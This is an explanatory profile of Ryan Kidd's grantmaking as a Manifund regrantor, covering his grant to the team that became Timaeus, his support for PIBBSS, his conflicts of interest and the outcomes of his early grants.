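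Other readers doubted the multiplier effect itself. One had helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020, hoping for this effect. The clearest change this reader saw was in a participant with no prior interest in AI safety, who left their job to make AI more capable at OpenAI. The reader still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but warned that anyone who influences many careers quickly will know little about where those careers lead. Another critic said that new organisations tend to drift towards easier problems, and that MATS had done so when it dropped two mentors who worked on the hard ones. Kidd said the decision had been difficult, and that the selection committee and past scholars had informed it. The critic praised MATS as unusually well run but did not think deferring to a committee was a good excuse.

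Founding an organisation is also a hard first job in AI safety. A founder has to make difficult judgements without a mentor, and may not find out for a long time whether they were right. One reader could think of almost no successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder, though another asked whether Apollo had had one when it started. Unlike businesses, which learn from their customers, safety non-profits learn mainly from funders, AI companies and their own social circle, any of which may reward the wrong work. Several commenters therefore preferred founders who start from a neglected problem, and worried that incubators and pitches would produce organisations that duplicated existing ones.

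Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly and that those who start research organisations should often lead research too. But he thought it was relatively hard for a safety start-up to do much harm, given how much effort was already going into making AI more capable. He counted about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety and knew of only two start-ups from the field that sold training environments. This comparison depends on how many of the 150 are useful, which he and his critic disputed. The critic expected many more start-ups selling training environments within a year or two and offered to bet on it.

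By 2026 funders had more money to spend. Somo's *LISA Presents* advertised a talk by Kidd at LISA on 7 May about what was stopping funders from using the new money effectively and how quickly to expect progress in AI safety and security.

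## Giving grants through Manifund

Kidd also makes grants on a small scale. Since 2023 he has been a regrantor for Manifund, meaning he receives a budget and decides which projects to fund.

### How regranting works

Donors who care about AI safety but don't know the field well can give money to Manifund and divide it among regrantors whose judgement they trust. Each regrantor finds projects through people they know or among the proposals that applicants post on the site, then chooses one to fund and publishes the reasons. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission, then pays the money into an account from which the recipient can withdraw it. The process can be fast because one person decides, and when Manifund launched the programme, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks. The FTX Future Fund had pioneered the model with about $100 million in six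 months. Manifund started with about $2 million and 14 unpaid regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000.

Kidd began with $50,000, the bottom of that range. He received another $250,000 around the spring of 2024, $100,000 in mid-2025, and four deposits in 2026 that came to $145,000.

Kidd's public account on the site also includes donations to MATS, so its totals are larger than the amount he had to give away. In 2023 he received nine such donations, including one of $150,000, and then withdrew their exact total, $190,178. Later donations to MATS left the account the same way. Excluding all donations to MATS, he had received about $557,000 to give away by late 2026. He had given about $492,000 of it in 78 payments and had $65,000 left.

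### The grant that became Timaeus

Kidd's first grant is still his best known. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and two colleagues wanted to spend six months testing "developmental interpretability", a new way to study neural networks. They suspected that much of a network's internal structure forms during phase transitions, which are fairly abrupt changes during training. Their Manifund proposal was to look for these transitions in models already known to contain identifiable structures, examine what changed at each one, and compare the results with the structures found at the end of training. They would also assess privately whether the work might make AI more capable. They had applied to two other funders but had no money yet.

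Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland at MATS, became the main funder. Manifund says that Kidd and another regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, then added money because of Hubinger's endorsement. Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and a fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $143,200 in total.

Kidd's share was $20,000, or 40% of his budget at the time. He wrote that Hoogland had impressed him as a MATS scholar, and that Murfet was determined to build Australia's first dedicated academic AI safety lab. Kidd also knew many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to use their training, and he thought this research would suit them. The team needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and other funders were slower. One paper would cost about $40,000, roughly a year of an assistant's time, so Kidd paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors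 to pay for the rest. He admitted that he did not fully understand the research, even after reading several of the team's posts and watching several talks. He based the grant mainly on his confidence in the researchers and on Hubinger's opinion of them.

The team launched as an organisation called Timaeus in October 2023 and soon received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus wrote in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that the first project had validated the approach. Richardson (2025) agreed in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, citing numerous papers and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. However, Richardson works for Manifund and said he had low confidence in his views.

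Timaeus' second round of work, which Kidd did not fund, went less to plan. Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 and got $80,680. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the team never built its proposed detector for hidden "backdoors" in AI models and dropped a study of jailbreaking. The team's work on how training favours simple solutions did lead to two papers.

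In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 grant like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme's whole budget up to then. By the same method, Kidd's $20,000 would be worth about $1.07 million.

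That is too high even if one accepts the comparison. The calculation assumes Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself to investors every year, but each new sale shrinks the stakes of earlier investors. If it had sold a fifth each year from 2023 to 2026, the return would be about 27-fold. Counting only the $108 million that Resolution is sure to get lowers the return to about 18-fold.

The 20% is a guess too. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and the rest from the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and does not mention Timaeus. A large grant also shows only that a funder trusts the researchers, and it may be years before anyone knows whether their work made AI safer.

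Kidd deserves little of the credit for this. Without him, the team would still have had $123,000 and Hubinger's backing, and Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding even without Manifund. Kidd's money most likely paid for half a year of a research assistant's time, some months before the team could otherwise have afforded it.

His public support may have helped too. Hoogland was fairly sure that Manifund's open backing played a significant role in later fundraising, and Manifund (2025) wrote that comments by Hubinger and Kidd had likely helped. A later Manifund post instead credits Hubinger, Abramovitch and Weinberg. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, remembered "a bit of 'regrantor game of chicken'" over Timaeus, when everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody knew who should pay. Kidd funded it before it had much of a track record.

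### What he funds

Most of Kidd's grants are small. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, he made 38 of the 146 grants in the round from April 2025 to June 2026, but these made up only about a tenth of the money. Across all his years as a regrantor, about two thirds of his payments have been for $5,000 or less, including some that cover a student's trip to a conference.

The largest grant, $39,000 in 2024, went to an online textbook on current AI safety research. Kidd thought that student groups should drive much of the field's growth, and that they needed ready-made course material. The grant was the minimum needed for one author to work on the book full-time for six months. Kidd's budget was five times larger than the year before, so he considered the grant equivalent to $7,800 then. Compared with what he had funded that year, he thought the textbook was probably more than good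 enough to deserve that amount.

Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a research programme now called PrincInt. He gave $20,000 to Luthien, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $19,997 to Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models. He also gave $5,000 to the *AI 2027* forecasters. In autumn 2026, he gave $5,000 to PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

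On his profile, Kidd calls his ethics "largely preference utilitarian and cosmopolitan", which means roughly that he wants to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and counts people everywhere equally. His stated priorities are neglected AI safety work that does little to make AI more capable, democratic control of dangerous technologies, and making society more resilient to pandemics, war between great powers and totalitarianism. The proposals he asks for include new non-profits, incubators, and offices outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

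His AI grants fit this list fairly well. He has funded an incubator, an office in Sydney and a campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China. He has given much less to work on pandemics, and the clearest example is $4,000 for a symposium in Cambridge. The first item on his list of requests is funding for PhDs in AI safety, yet the only grant plainly about graduate study is $500 for application fees. This may just reflect who applied. He has also given about $35,000 to journalism, films, videos and a musical about AI, although public outreach isn't among his listed priorities.

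In November 2025 Kidd gave $10,000 to a project called "CaML - AGI alignment to nonhumans", a grant that is hard to reconcile with what he had written earlier. In 2024 he had put $1,500 towards a conference on AI, animals and digital minds. About a quarter of the sessions were about digital minds, so he took a quarter of $5,500 and rounded up. He opposed aligning the first transformative AI systems with the interests of nonhumans because he thought it would complicate the already difficult job of preventing catastrophe and keeping AI answerable to democratic institutions. He preferred to settle what we owe to other creatures later, after long reflection. He may have changed his mind by the time of the CaML grant, or seen some other value in the project.

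### Why he funded PIBBSS

PIBBSS brings experienced academics from other fields into AI safety, and Kidd explained why he supported it in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He still thought MATS had the better overall research portfolio. About half of MATS's technical research was basic and half applied, whereas PIBBSS mainly backed speculative basic research with a low chance of success. But given what the AI companies and MATS were already doing, he considered speculative work neglected, and he thought it might prove critical if alignment was harder than he expected or advanced AI took longer to arrive.

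He also thought that PIBBSS could develop connectors, people who open up new lines of research, better than MATS could. He estimated that developing one ideally takes 12 to 24 months, while MATS then lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose scholars to suit its mentors rather than for their own ideas. As evidence that PIBBSS could develop connectors, he named three of its researchers, including Gabriel Weil, who works on using tort law to make AI companies liable for harm.

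Kidd worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract funders but would leave the field without a place for "weird ideas". He had not examined how it chose applicants. He did not know how to evaluate speculative research and preferred to defer to people with that expertise, which he thought PIBBSS had. He acknowledged that his money would make less difference to an organisation with a large budget than to a small new project, so he gave the minimum the project would accept and left time for others to contribute.

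Kidd's reasoning is candid, and it led him to fund something his own programme does badly. He had a good case for funding speculative research in general, but he could not judge PIBBSS's research, had not looked at its selection process and expected his money to matter relatively little, so he did not have much reason to choose PIBBSS over another group doing speculative research.

### Conflicts of interest

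Kidd runs one organisation in the field he funds, sits on the board of another and advises several more. Some of his grants have gone to groups he advises. Catalyze Impact received $15,000, two Australian projects run by the head of AI Safety ANZ received $14,901 and $5,167, and BASE received $5,000. Together these grants make up about 8% of his giving.

His disclosures can be thorough. With the Catalyze grant, he explained that he was an unpaid adviser and would not accept money for the role. He also disclosed that one of Catalyze's team had been a MATS scholar, that many of its future participants would probably be MATS alumni, and that funders might judge MATS by its alumni's achievements. Catalyze also hoped to run its programme at LISA. A few months earlier, he had mentioned that Hoogland was a MATS alumnus but said he did not consider this a conflict. His reasoning about Catalyze applies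 to Timaeus too, since its success makes MATS look good.

In late 2024 Kidd offered to partly fund a study of the impact of AI safety organisations. He disclosed his roles at MATS, LISA, Catalyze and AI Safety ANZ, and said his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. To limit these "obvious conflicts of interest", he left room for other donors and asked the researcher to publish the key results so that outsiders could find mistakes. The offer does not appear among his completed grants.

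He funded the two Australian projects in full rather than leaving room for other donors. He argued that they were cheap and that, for the training course, he knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders did. He probably did, but his knowledge came from the same connections that gave him a stake. This is common in regranting. For example, Hubinger was a good judge of Hoogland because he had mentored him.

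Kidd has given none of his budget to MATS or LISA. Richardson criticised another regrantor for putting $250,000 into his own organisation's project, and thought such grants called for extra scepticism. But MATS also raises money on Manifund, about $290,000 through Kidd's account so far. Kidd reported that donations for the winter 2023–24 programme paid for 8.5 additional scholars. He is therefore asking for money on a site where he also helps decide who gets it, and some of the other regrantors are MATS mentors.

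Manifund responds to such worries by being open. Anyone can see who made a grant, how much it was and why, and can object in the comments. When the programme launched, a reader complained that one regrantor had little experience and was a founder's partner. The founder replied that the two had since married and that both had budgets so they could test the site, and invited readers to judge her grants. The reader found this somewhat easier to accept.

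The system works less well when reasons are missing. Manifund's page on the 2025 round shows many regrantors' explanations beside the projects that raised the most. Kidd helped fund three of the top eight, but the page gives no explanation for any of his contributions. In 2024 he gave $20,000 to the project "AI Policy Breakthroughs — Empowering Insiders". His account now lists it only as "Project deleted", so a new visitor cannot see what the money was for.

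### How other early grants turned out

*Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, one of the early grants with a published follow-up, had a mixed result. Kidd gave $1,000 and Neel Nanda, another regrantor, gave $8,000 for an updated survey of research in the field. Open Philanthropy and other donors then added $17,000. The survey came out that December and was about as comprehensive as the previous year's, but it got roughly half as many upvotes on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a polished version for policymakers, so it never appeared, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson would have supported the grant even if he had known the result. Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant.

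Kidd gave $5,000 to Apart Research, which trains people through AI safety projects, around the beginning of 2024. By June 2025, Apart was urgently seeking funding to stay open. Kidd gave another $10,000 towards the $135,000 it raised, most of which came from the regrantor Richard Ngo. PIBBSS also received further funding through Manifund when Gavin Leech gave it $25,000 in December 2025.

To raise money for another round, Manifund (2026) described six successes among its early grants. Kidd had helped to fund only one of them, Timaeus. His grants are so small that this is weak evidence about his judgement either way, but the organisers of a separate $1 million grant round evidently trust it. Manifund announced that they recruited him in 2026 as one of their first three reviewers.
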